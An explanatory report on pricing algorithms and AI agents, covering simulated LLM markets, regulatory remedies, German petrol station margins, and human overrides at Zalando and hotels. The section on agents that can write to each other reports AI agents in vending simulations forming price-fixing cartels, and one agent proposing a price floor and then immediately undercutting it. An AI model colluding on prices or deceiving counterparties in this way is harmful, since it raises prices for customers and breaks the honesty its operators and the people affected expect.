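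Fish and colleagues also measured how agents reacted to each other's prices in the later rounds. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the profit wording set its next price about 0.01 lower, and one with the undercutting wording about 0.002 lower. The researchers describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment is very mild. The agents seem to have avoided price cuts because they might start price wars, yet these figures suggest that their rivals would hardly have responded. Small movements in a settled market may be a poor guide to how an agent would respond to a large cut.

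The effect of an instruction's wording also depends on the model. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared two wordings on nine model families, using a scale on which 0 is the competitive price and values near 1 are close to monopoly. The more competitive wording lowered the median for GPT-5 from 0.54 to 0.36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1 with both wordings. Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, spent most of its runs selling below cost with the more competitive wording. An owner who found a wording that worked on one model and reused it on another could end up charging near-monopoly prices or going bankrupt.

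Asking the software about collusion doesn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. More generally, an agent's written reasoning does not settle whether its pricing is collusive.

The owner has complete control over the wording of the instruction but rather little over the prices. The practical alternative to reading the instruction is to test it by running the exact wording on the exact model in a simulated market and looking at the prices.

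### Three remedies

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three ways of bringing prices down, using the same market and the same two wordings but a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

The first remedy changes the instruction by adding a warning that somebody is monitoring the market. The second changes the agent's profits. A simulated regulator keeps a running total of how much each seller has overcharged, multiplies it by the probability of detection, and subtracts the result from the profit that the agent sees:

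reported profit = actual profit − probability of detection × accumulated overcharge

For example, if an agent earns 30 in a round, its accumulated overcharge is 20 and the probability of detection is 10%, it sees a profit of 28. The probability rises as prices move further above the competitive level. Nobody tells the agent about the regulator or the formula.

The third remedy adds a seller that charges random prices centred on 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. This extra seller lowers the competitive price for the two agents to about 1.38.

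| Remedy | Average price, profit wording | Runs above competitive price | Average price, undercutting wording | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning in the instruction | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| Added seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

With the profit wording, the warning removed 57% of the excess over the competitive price, and expected damages removed 86%. The warning is the only remedy a firm could adopt by itself in five minutes, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs that used it. With the undercutting wording, average prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it, though with only seven runs the difference may well be due to chance.

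Expected damages worked well here partly because they are easy to impose in a simulation. The regulator has to know the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the demand formula. The simulation also charges the agent a small amount every round. A real authority would be more likely to investigate for years and then impose one large penalty, and an agent given 100 rounds of history would have nothing to learn from until then.

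The added seller brought prices down the most, but this only works if somebody supplies and sells actual goods. Garra acknowledges that it also changes two things at once, giving customers another option and disturbing the pattern between the two agents. A seller that sets prices at random can't take part in any pattern of reward and punishment, so the agents gain nothing from it by keeping their own prices high.

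DeepSeek-V3.1 was also less prone to high prices than GPT-4. With the undercutting wording and no remedy, its average price was below the competitive price. The remedies might be less effective on a model more prone to high prices. Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the best intervention differs by model: a veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, but GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every intervention they tried.

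### One model behind several sellers

Fish and colleagues kept their agents' prompts out of the model's training data. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026), a theoretical paper, examines what could happen if sellers' results were used for training. In its scenario, two competitors take their prices from the same AI, which its supplier periodically retrains on how those prices performed. The AI is therefore a kind of shared pricing software, a tool that one supplier provides to several competing sellers.

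Each seller charges a high or a low price. With one of the profit levels that the model allows, the payoffs look like this, with seller A's profit first:

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| A charges low | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

As with the two shops, each seller earns more with the low price, whatever the other charges. Here the difference is always exactly 0.5.

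Two numbers describe the AI. The propensity, θ, is the probability that it favours high prices in a given round. Sellers can't observe it. The output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the recommendation a seller receives matches what the AI favours in that round. The AI draws the two sellers' recommendations separately, so at low fidelity they often differ, and at a fidelity of 1 they are always the same.

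Retraining compares the average profit from high prices with the average profit from low prices, and shifts the propensity towards whichever earned more. Suppose the propensity is 0.5 and the fidelity is 0.9. Both sellers then charge the high price in 41% of rounds and the low price in another 41%, and their prices differ in the remaining 18%. Because the two prices usually match, high prices earn 2.73 on average and low prices 2.27, so retraining raises the propensity. If the fidelity is only 0.6, their prices differ much more often. High prices then earn 2.28 on average and low prices 2.72, so retraining lowers the propensity.

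The comparison at high fidelity is misleading because it attributes to the high price profit that comes from the rival's high price. Software that estimates demand while ignoring competitors has much the same flaw. If the supplier compared only rounds in which the rival charged the same price, the low price would earn 0.5 more every time.

Cao and Hu find the fidelity at which high prices become possible in the long run:

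threshold = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) ÷ r))

Here r is half of what each seller earns when both charge the high price, and profit when both charge the low price is fixed at 2. In the example r is 1.5, so the threshold is about 0.79. The AI always ends up recommending low prices if fidelity is below the threshold, while above it the result depends on the AI's initial propensity to recommend high prices. At a fidelity of 0.9, an initial propensity above about 8% rises to about 92%, and both sellers then charge the high price in three rounds out of four. A lower initial propensity falls to zero. At perfect fidelity, any initial propensity strictly between 0 and 1 leads to high prices all the time.

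A careful firm would want high fidelity. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their answers are, and firms often set it close to zero so that the same question gets the same answer. Cao and Hu point out that a low temperature also makes competitors' prices more alike.

Infrequent retraining can also make things worse. An unusual run of results can push the AI from one outcome to the other when there are few rounds per update, but such runs average out over many rounds. The range of starting points from which either outcome is possible shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as much data halves it. Cao and Hu report that the major suppliers typically update their models every 6 to 12 months, which would mean a lot of data per update. An AI that starts out favouring high prices will then almost certainly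 keep doing so, as will one that starts out favouring low enough prices.

Staff can lower the effective fidelity by overriding recommendations. In the example, employees at both sellers would have to replace more than about 28% of the recommendations with coin tosses to bring fidelity from 0.9 to below the threshold. According to the abstract of the revised paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, using different suppliers also pushes the market towards competition. The new title drops the word "collusion", which seems sensible because neither seller in the model reacts to or punishes the other.

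All of this depends on the supplier learning which prices made money and adjusting its recommendations. Cao and Hu note that Google and Anthropic have made data sharing the default for some users. But a general-purpose model trains on so much other data that the results of two competing shops might barely affect it. A specialised pricing tool that serves most of one industry would fit this assumption better. In either case, the supplier decides when and how to retrain, and the sellers may not notice.

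### Markets of different models

Real competitors may well buy their models from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The agents saw only prices and their own results, and received a shortened form of the profit wording. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Profit gain is again 0% at competitive profit and 100% at monopoly profit.

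| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
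| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT row shows why profit alone is a bad measure. Profits there were below the competitive level because prices had drifted so high that customers stopped buying. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller likewise priced too high, staying at its opening price of 3.00 and earning less than half of the competitive profit. A price ceiling of 2.05 would have helped both owners and customers in those runs by ruling out 3.00, but it would not have prevented collusion at or below the monopoly price.

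Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% across all mixed markets and 40% in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini to a market of DeepSeek agents raised prices considerably. Lee traces this to the opening rounds. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. Lee let the models choose their opening prices, though an owner could easily specify one in the instruction.

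The sellers that kept prices up gained less than the sellers that undercut them. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that small gap raised DeepSeek's profit above Gemini's by 28% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time. High prices lasted in these markets with very little retaliation, which makes them look more like spurious collusion than genuine collusion.

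Profit came closest to the competitive level in the market with one of each model, and this is the best-supported effect of mixing models. None of the effects of mixing two models remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the result for Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches run a day apart.

Other differences between sellers may matter more than which model they use. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that, in experiments with open-source models, prices were 22% above the competitive level when the agents were alike. The figure fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had access to different data. High prices also broke down when there were more competitors or when the opponent was a Q-learner.

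In Lee's markets, the rival's choice of supplier, which a manager can't control, mattered about as much as the manager's own choice. Testing the firm's agent against copies of itself would not have shown this.

### Agents that can write to each other

In all of the experiments above, agents saw only prices and market results. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, runs simulations in which AI agents manage competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another. High prices in these simulations can come from an explicit agreement, which is different from tacit collusion.

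In tests, language-model agents regularly agree with rivals to fix prices. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 in a February 2026 test, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted a rival's proposal to coordinate and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was collusion that someone might report. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers a separate set of business simulations, in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the difference.

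The agreements don't always last. In July 2026, three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, recounts that the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, which hurt its rivals but saved its customers only one cent a bottle. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements during the year, Sol two and Kimi one.

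The instruction in these simulations puts the agents under pressure. The prompt for Claude Mythos Preview, quoted on a web page titled *Andon Labs*, includes a threat to shut down agents that make too little money. A shop owner would probably write a milder prompt, and the agents might then behave differently.

People can at least control messaging directly. Whoever sets up the agent decides whether it can email competitors, and can keep a copy of everything it sends. Removing the email tool would stop this kind of agreement, but not the high prices that Fish and colleagues found, because their agents never had such a tool.

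### From simulated to real markets

None of these experiments involved a real customer, but companies have begun to use the technology. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Simulations can't show whether prices there have risen as a result.

Some of the high prices in the shorter experiments might have come down eventually if the runs had continued. Fish and colleagues stopped after 300 rounds. In a similar two-seller test by the consultancy Keystone, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached the competitive price only after 500 to 700 rounds, and GPT-4o sometimes hadn't reached it after 3,000. If sellers set one price a day, 500 rounds would take more than a year, and customers would be overpaying during that time.

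Keystone also suggests that smarter models are less likely to keep prices high. GPT-5.2's results don't fit that very well, and Fable 5's record with cartels fits it even less, although Fable 5 could send messages.

The simulated markets are also unusually stable. Costs never change, no competitor leaves, none enters unless the researcher adds one, and no manager looks at the prices. Garra's added seller and the experiments with dissimilar agents both suggest that a messier market would have lower prices, so the exact figures should not be applied to any real industry. The finding that small changes in wording, model or opponent can change prices a lot is better supported, because several research groups have found it and it has appeared with several models.

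Even a good test can go out of date. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, point out that suppliers update the models they host, so the version a firm has checked may not be the one it is running. A firm could leave its instruction unchanged for a year and still end up with a different pricing algorithm. To keep the test result valid, the firm would have to fix the model version in its contract or repeat the test after every update.

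## German petrol stations after automated pricing arrived

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure how its widespread adoption affected prices in a real market. Profit margins rose, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

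That resembles what happened in the simulations, but here nobody could inspect the programs. Fuel retailers keep their pricing technology secret, as suppliers do their customer lists, so the researchers had to infer from prices alone which stations had adopted the software. Many of the doubts about the study come from that inference.

### Working out who had adopted

Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest petrol. The January 2021 version of the study covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers calculated each station's margin by taking the average weekday price of the most popular petrol and subtracting tax and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage area. The average margin was 8.3 cents a litre. They had no sales figures, so they could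 not measure profits.

The researchers then looked for sudden changes in three markers of how each station set prices: how often it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. For each marker, they tested successive weeks as possible turning points and picked the one where behaviour before and after differed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if its turning points for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other.

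By this test, 3,323 stations, or 21%, counted as adopters. Stations with a turning point in the number of price changes went from an average of six changes a day to nine. Where response time had a turning point, it fell from 64 minutes to 54, a modest improvement for software marketed on its speed. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise the version accepted for publication in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version replaced one marker, the size of price changes, with the station's reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather, and again classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

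A single turning point is weak evidence of adoption, since 82% of stations had one in at least one marker. Two close together are better evidence, but about 16% of stations would pass that test by chance if every station had three turning points scattered at random over the three years. Chance does not explain why more than half of the apparent adoptions fell in the spring and summer of 2017, which made up only a sixth of the period.

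A trade magazine reported that software from a2i Systems, a Danish supplier, had been available in Germany since that summer. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in the German market. Other suppliers were active there, including Kalibrate, which has had contracts with two German brands. Even so, the researchers could not confirm from a supplier's records that any station had adopted such software.

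### Separating the software from the stations that chose it

Adopters tended to be in denser areas and to face more competitors. When the researchers compared adopters with other stations, adjusting for observable differences, the software seemed to have almost no effect on margins. They distrusted that result because a station may buy software just when its business is changing for another reason. For example, an owner may adopt the software after a new rival opens across the road, when margins would be falling anyway.

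To get around this, they used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted as a proxy for the brand's own decision, which they couldn't observe either. A brand such as Shell or Esso can offer its stations training, technical support and subsidies, and its head office is unlikely to base a national decision on one station's local problems. When the share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own chance of adopting rose by about 6.5 points.

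Suppose 40% of brand A's stations adopt the pricing software and none of brand B's do, and average margins then rise by 0.4 cents more at A than at B. If the software is the only reason for the difference, it added an average of 1 cent at the stations that adopted it (0.4 cents ÷ 40%). Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The real calculation also adjusts for local population, weather, the number of competitors and lasting differences between stations.

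### Margins rose where every competitor adopted

The table compares the accepted version's results, as reported by Clark and Ershov and in the published abstract, with the more detailed figures from 2021. In the last two rows, a small market has two or three stations in the accepted version and exactly two in the 2021 version.

| Stations or markets | Change in margin, accepted version | Change in margin, 2021 version |
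|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | About 15% | 0.8 cents a litre (9%) |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No increase | 0.3 cents, not statistically different from zero |
| Small markets where only some stations adopted | No increase | −0.8 cents, not statistically different from zero |
| Small markets where every station adopted | Almost 40% | 3.2 cents (38%) |

In the 2021 version, pump prices in the last group rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, relative to markets without the software. Nobody knows how far above the competitive level prices in those markets already were. Germany had introduced price reporting partly because its regulators suspected tacit collusion.

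The 38% figure is based on few markets. Of nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, 780 had no adopter, 390 had one, and only about 100 had two. Given the margin of error, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10% to 66%.

Other versions give different figures, 28% in the 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues and 30% in the notice for a talk that Ershov gave in 2024. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still quotes the 28%, without mentioning that it applies only where both stations had adopted, and treats it as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude.

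The comparison with stations that had no competitor is weaker than it looks, because their estimated increase of 0.3 cents could be as high as 1.3, which is more than the 0.9 cents at adopting stations with competitors. The contrast between one adopter and two is more informative, because it is hard to see why better demand prediction alone would raise margins only once the competing station had the software too.

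### A start date that depends on two owners

In the 2021 version, the researchers also tracked what happened after the second station in a two-station market adopted automated pricing. They measured how much more often one station answered the other's price cut with a cut of its own within five minutes, and counted the days when the usually more expensive station undercut the other.

| Time since both had adopted | Change in margin, cents a litre | Answering a cut within five minutes, percentage points | Days with undercutting, percentage points |
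|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6 | −3 |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | +8 | −6 |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 | +23 | −21 |

Assad and colleagues conclude that margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted automated pricing, because only the last increase is statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimates also fit a gradual rise that started earlier. The last row covers everything after the first year, so the full rise may have taken until well into the second year. In markets with one adopter, margins stayed flat.

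If the owners had decided at launch to charge more, or if the software had come with high prices built in, margins should have jumped as soon as the second station switched over. The slow rise suggests that something changed during operation. The stations were more likely to match each other's price cuts quickly, but not each other's increases. Assad and colleagues infer that the algorithms learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival cuts its price too within minutes.

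In a market with two stations, each owner controls only one of the two software launches that precede higher margins. Suppose one station launches its software in January 2017 and its only competitor launches in July. The first owner sees no effect for six months, and then no clear effect for another year. Margins are clearly higher from July 2018, a year after the competitor's launch, which the first owner may not have known about. By then the first owner has changed nothing for 18 months, and an annual review would have found nothing to worry about.

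This is much like Harrington's story of the two managers, and it makes the operating gap hard for one station to close alone. Testing the software before launch wouldn't help unless the test included a rival that adopts automated pricing later. A cap on the station's own margin could limit the rise even if the station knew nothing about the rival.

It is not known whether one owner could reverse the rise by switching the software off. The researchers treat adoption as permanent, so the study contains no shutdowns. If the effect needs two algorithms, one shutdown should end it, at least once the remaining software has adapted. But Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), who modelled a platform through which petrol stations shared prices, warn in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* that removing a single participant may not stop coordination.

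### Other explanations

First, the researchers may have misidentified the adopters. A station that still sets prices by hand might look automated because it has to keep up with a faster rival. If this happened often, the two stations in a market would usually seem to adopt together, but they seemed to in only about 30 markets. The results didn't change when the researchers left those markets out, required the turning points to fall within two weeks, or required them to show up in diesel prices as well.

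Errors in identifying adopters could still distort the estimated size of the effect. Assad and colleagues say that missed adopters would make it look smaller. That is true of a simple comparison, because some stations with the software are counted as not having it, but the brand method can overstate the effect. In the earlier example, if the test detects only half of brand A's adopters, the researchers see 20% adoption instead of 40%, with the same 0.4-cent rise. They then calculate an effect of 2 cents per station instead of the true 1 cent.

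The estimated fall of 21 percentage points in how often the more expensive station undercut the other looks too large. In markets without adopters, this happened on only about 10% of days, and a 10% rate can't fall by 21 points. Either the rate started much higher in markets where both stations adopted, or the estimate is exaggerated. But failing to identify some adopters can't produce an effect where none exists, so the finding that margins rose is more reliable than any of the percentages.

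A change of strategy by managers is harder to rule out. The brand method works only if the head office's decision affects margins through the software alone, and a head office may well revise its pricing policy when it rolls out new software. A general instruction to charge more should have raised margins at stations without competitors and in markets with one adopter, but margins rose in neither case. However, an instruction to avoid starting price wars might raise margins only where the rival had received a similar one, which would fit the pattern.

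The researchers also used a method that doesn't depend on the brand. Most pricing software needs a good internet connection, so they used the quality of local broadband to predict adoption, and again found higher margins. They could not use this method for the key comparison, because two stations in the same postcode have the same broadband. The result for markets where both stations adopted therefore depends on the brand method. Shell's 2015 promise to match the lowest nearby price for loyalty-card holders had also raised prices, but the results held when the researchers excluded Shell stations and their direct competitors.

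The data also can't show whether competing stations used the same software supplier. Stations must report a new price within a minute, but the data don't identify the software behind it. If competitors did share a supplier, its own programming or retraining might have aligned their prices, as in Cao and Hu's model, even if the stations' algorithms learned nothing about each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software that petrol stations use. A lawsuit might also reveal these details, and one in California already accuses station operators of colluding through AI-powered software, as ABC News reported in *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026).

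Finally, the algorithms may have failed to learn that undercutting was profitable, which would make the high prices spurious collusion. Assad and colleagues respond that margins would then have started high and fallen as the software improved. Margins rose instead, and the quick responses to price cuts suggest that undercutting had become less profitable.

This answer works well against software that starts with high prices and is slow to correct them. It works less well against software that ignores competitors when it estimates demand. The error in those estimates can build up when prices move together, as petrol prices do whenever wholesale costs change. The one algorithm with a published description, a2i's, takes competitors' prices into account. But the description doesn't make clear how the algorithm learns or whether it plans beyond the current price, and a2i denies having sold it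 in Germany.

The data count against Brown and MacKay's proposed mechanism, in which a fast seller discourages a slow one from discounting. If that mechanism were at work, prices should rise most where only one station has the software, but Assad and colleagues found no rise there.

### How long people took in Perth

A delay of a year shows that the outcome developed after launch, but it does not show that software learned to produce it, because people who coordinate prices are also slow. Assad and colleagues mention that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise prices, despite an explicit agreement among their members.

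The closest comparison is Perth, Australia, where people coordinated petrol prices without a pricing algorithm. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied 15 years of prices from every station in the city. Over about three years, the dominant companies moved the market to a new pricing pattern by raising prices first and running price experiments. The experiments created focal points, meaning prices or days for price changes that stood out enough for competitors to follow without discussing them. In their 2016 draft, Byrne and de Roos identify BP as the company that ran the experiments. In slides discussing *Learning to Coordinate*, Rahman (2016) reports that margins grew by up to 75%.

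Perth's rules may have sped this up. Stations there could set only one price a day, a restriction meant to help drivers shop around. Byrne says in UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* that the limit prevented retailers from bargaining within a day over who would move first. In Melbourne, which had no such limit, a dispute over timing lasted most of five years.

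The German stations were faster in calendar time than people in either city, although the measures differ. The three years in Perth cover a whole transition, while the German year is the time before a rise became statistically clear. The German stations were slower when measured by the number of prices set. A Perth station set about 1,100 daily prices in three years, while a German station that changed its price nine times a day would make about 3,300 changes in one year.

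Even 3,300 is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of rounds that simulated Q-learners need. Assad and colleagues explain the gap by supposing that a simulated round lasts a few minutes, whether or not the price changes. It seems more likely that the German software had trained on past data or learned by a more efficient method, if software caused the rise at all.

In Perth, people at BP chose to run the experiments and could have stopped them. German station owners could also have stepped in, since pricing software lets them set a minimum price or change its goal. According to one supplier that Assad and colleagues cite, 80% to 90% of owners leave the software in its default operation.

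## Managers who can override the algorithm

Most German petrol stations reportedly leave their pricing software alone, but managers at Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, override theirs every week. The company has also run experiments that blocked some of these overrides at random in order to measure what they were worth. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

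### How Zalando sets a price

Every product starts at full price. Later, software sets a separate discount for each country, between 0% and 70%. Each week, a forecasting program predicts how many units the product would sell at 15 different discounts. A second program then picks the discounts with the highest predicted profit, given the available stock and a revenue target.

Guardrails limit how large a discount can be and how much a price can change from week to week. Zalando needs them because its forecasts are unreliable. Most products sell few units in a given week, and fashion items aren't sold for long enough to build up much sales history. If ten discounts would all earn about the same but the forecast for one is far too optimistic, the software will choose that one. A limit on weekly changes keeps the price close to those at which Zalando has recent sales.

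Category managers then look at the result. Each follows a small part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can replace the software's discount. They usually do this once a week. They can lower a price but not raise it, and they always propose the same discount for every country.

Pricing managers in each country approve or reject these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's targets, and don't review individual prices. Reviewing each price seems impractical because an average category contains about 39,000 products, and looking at each one for ten seconds would take 108 hours.

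Overrides accounted for about 7% of daily price observations, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Products with overrides therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the others. Managers often step in when a product is selling badly and stock is piling up, so the lower profit alone doesn't show that they were wrong.

### Two experiments that blocked overrides

In the first experiment, Zalando blocked only overrides that already looked like mistakes. Its software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at its own price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. The experiment covered the bottom half of this ranking, about 32,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, randomly chosen groups of similar products kept the software's price, while the rest got the manager's. The category managers didn't know about the experiment.

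The second experiment covered Zalando's whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, the company blocked every override in the randomly chosen groups.

| Effect of blocking overrides | First experiment | Second experiment, products with overrides | Second experiment, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Up by about a third | Up by about 15% | Down 0.3% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −5.5% |
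| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −3.7%, possibly chance |
| Profit | +237% | −13%, possibly chance | −3.6%, possibly chance |

The 237% figure is so large partly because the starting point was so low. Huelden and colleagues split the first experiment's products into two groups by the predicted quality of the override, and in one group the overridden products were losing money on average. The managers had given up so much margin that Zalando earned more when it sold about a third as many units.

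In the second experiment, the effect of blocking overrides varied with how the software rated them. Blocking those in the better half cut profit by 32%. Blocking those in the worse half seemed to raise profit by about 10%, but that could be chance. Zalando would therefore do best to allow the promising overrides and block the rest, and it can tell them apart with forecasts it already makes.

The software can identify a good override even though it set a different price itself. Huelden and colleagues believe the guardrails explain this. The software may predict that a 60% discount will earn more than a 40% discount, but the limit on weekly changes prevents it from setting the larger one. A manager isn't bound by that limit, so if they independently pick 60%, that is a reason to trust the forecast.

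Much of the harm from overrides probably came from the uniform discount. A price cut that clears a coat from the shelves in one country may be deeper than necessary in another, and the software would have set the two prices separately. Some managers also told the researchers that they distrusted the software because they couldn't see how it set prices.

Two weeks is a short time to judge a clearance sale. When sales fell by 65%, the unsold clothes stayed in the warehouse, and Zalando may have had to discount them even more heavily later. If the profit figures leave out any later discounts, the first experiment makes the software look better than it was.

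Every override lowered a price, so when overrides were blocked, buyers paid about a third more for the products where Zalando gained most. The small price fall across the whole range suggests that buyers recovered some of this loss on other products. Huelden and colleagues think the software cut other prices slightly to keep the overall price level in balance.

### Hotels where a person approves every price

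Zalando's software sets a price unless somebody objects. At the nine hotels studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Decisions* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2021), the software only recommends prices, and no price changes until the manager confirms it. In principle, this gives the hotel managers much tighter control.

Most of the hotels are family businesses with about 50 rooms, and their managers have little time for pricing. The data cover more than five million prices over about 14 months. The algorithm's recommendation for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only once every 35 days on average, so a guest could easily pay a price based on a month-old forecast.

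When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 85% of the time. This rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10% since the last update. The software's dashboard makes this the easier choice, because entering a different price means opening another tab. The managers mostly decided when to accept the software's price, and much less often chose a different one.

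Garcia and colleagues argue that this arrangement creates an incentive for exaggerated recommendations, whether from the software or whoever programs it. Managers changed the price less than 1% of the time when the recommendation hadn't changed since the last update, but more than 11% of the time when it had moved by more than 10%. A supplier that wants busy managers to act sooner can therefore recommend bigger changes than it thinks are right. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations overstated the software's information by 25% on average, and by between 0% and 50% depending on the hotel.

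Suppose a room costs €100 and the software's data support a price of €110. With the €10 increase exaggerated by 25%, the software recommends €112.50, and a manager who accepts that price charges €2.50 too much. When the data support a price below €100, the same manager charges too little.

The researchers inferred the exaggeration from the managers' behaviour, without inspecting the code. When managers set their own price, they changed it by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation, as if they didn't fully trust it. Managers who dislike large price changes might respond similarly, although the researchers' model allows for managers having their own information.

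According to that model, most of the hotels would reduce their losses from bad prices by about 10% if they handed all pricing to the software. About 70% of the gain would come from faster updates, and only 15% from removing the exaggeration. Full automation would also discard what the managers know about local demand, which is probably why the gain isn't larger.

### What an override teaches the algorithm

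An override can affect a learning pricing algorithm long after the next price change replaces it, because the software learns from sales, and sales depend on the price customers saw. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), published by the consultancy CRA, summarises a theoretical analysis of this problem by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang. Cohen works with CRA.

The extra data can help. If the software has only ever charged between €95 and €105 for a product, it has very little information about demand at €80. A manager who charges €80 for a week supplies that information. CRA reports that early overrides create value by improving what the software learns. Later overrides are most valuable when they correct the software's errors. This makes sense, because by then another week at €80 adds little new data and may reduce the firm's profit.

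Overrides can also make the sales data misleading. Imagine a hotel that sells 20 rooms a night at €100. The manager hears about a festival, rightly raises the price to €150 and sells 30 rooms. If the software has no information about the festival, its records associate a higher price with higher sales, and it may recommend prices that are far too high for an ordinary week.

A manager's price cut can cause a similar error. A fashion manager might notice that a coat has gone out of style and cut its price from €100 to €70, but it still sells badly. If the software has no data on the change in fashion, it may estimate that discounts do little for coat sales and stop offering them. Next season's buyers would then pay more.

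According to CRA, people and software together can do better than either alone if the manager's judgement differs enough from the software's to add information, but is not so biased that it cancels out the software's benefit. The 85% of hotel price changes that copied the recommendation would add little by this standard, since they only give the software data on how its own prices perform.

Approval also affects which of its own prices the software can learn from. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models a rental host who decides whether to approve each price the software recommends. The recommendation goes live with a probability that depends on the circumstances, and otherwise the host's preferred price does. The model ranges from full delegation, where the host approves every recommendation, to a host who approves none.

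Suppose a host accepts nearly every recommendation for ordinary weeks but always sets the Christmas price by hand. The software then has Christmas booking data only for the host's price, so it can't learn how its own price would have done. If the host's price does reasonably well, the software may start to recommend it, and the host, pleased that the two prices now match, approves it. Both the host and an investigator would later struggle to say whether a person or an algorithm had chosen the price.

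A firm can reduce these problems by recording the recommended price, the price it charged and the reason for any difference. Whoever retrains the software can then tell which prices were overrides, and can add the festival to its data or leave that week out.

### When people may refuse the algorithm's advice

So far, overrides have mattered mainly to the firm whose managers make them. Market prices also depend on rivals, whose software may react to an override. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié, Stypa and Werner report an experiment on what happens to market prices when people can choose whether to use a pricing algorithm.

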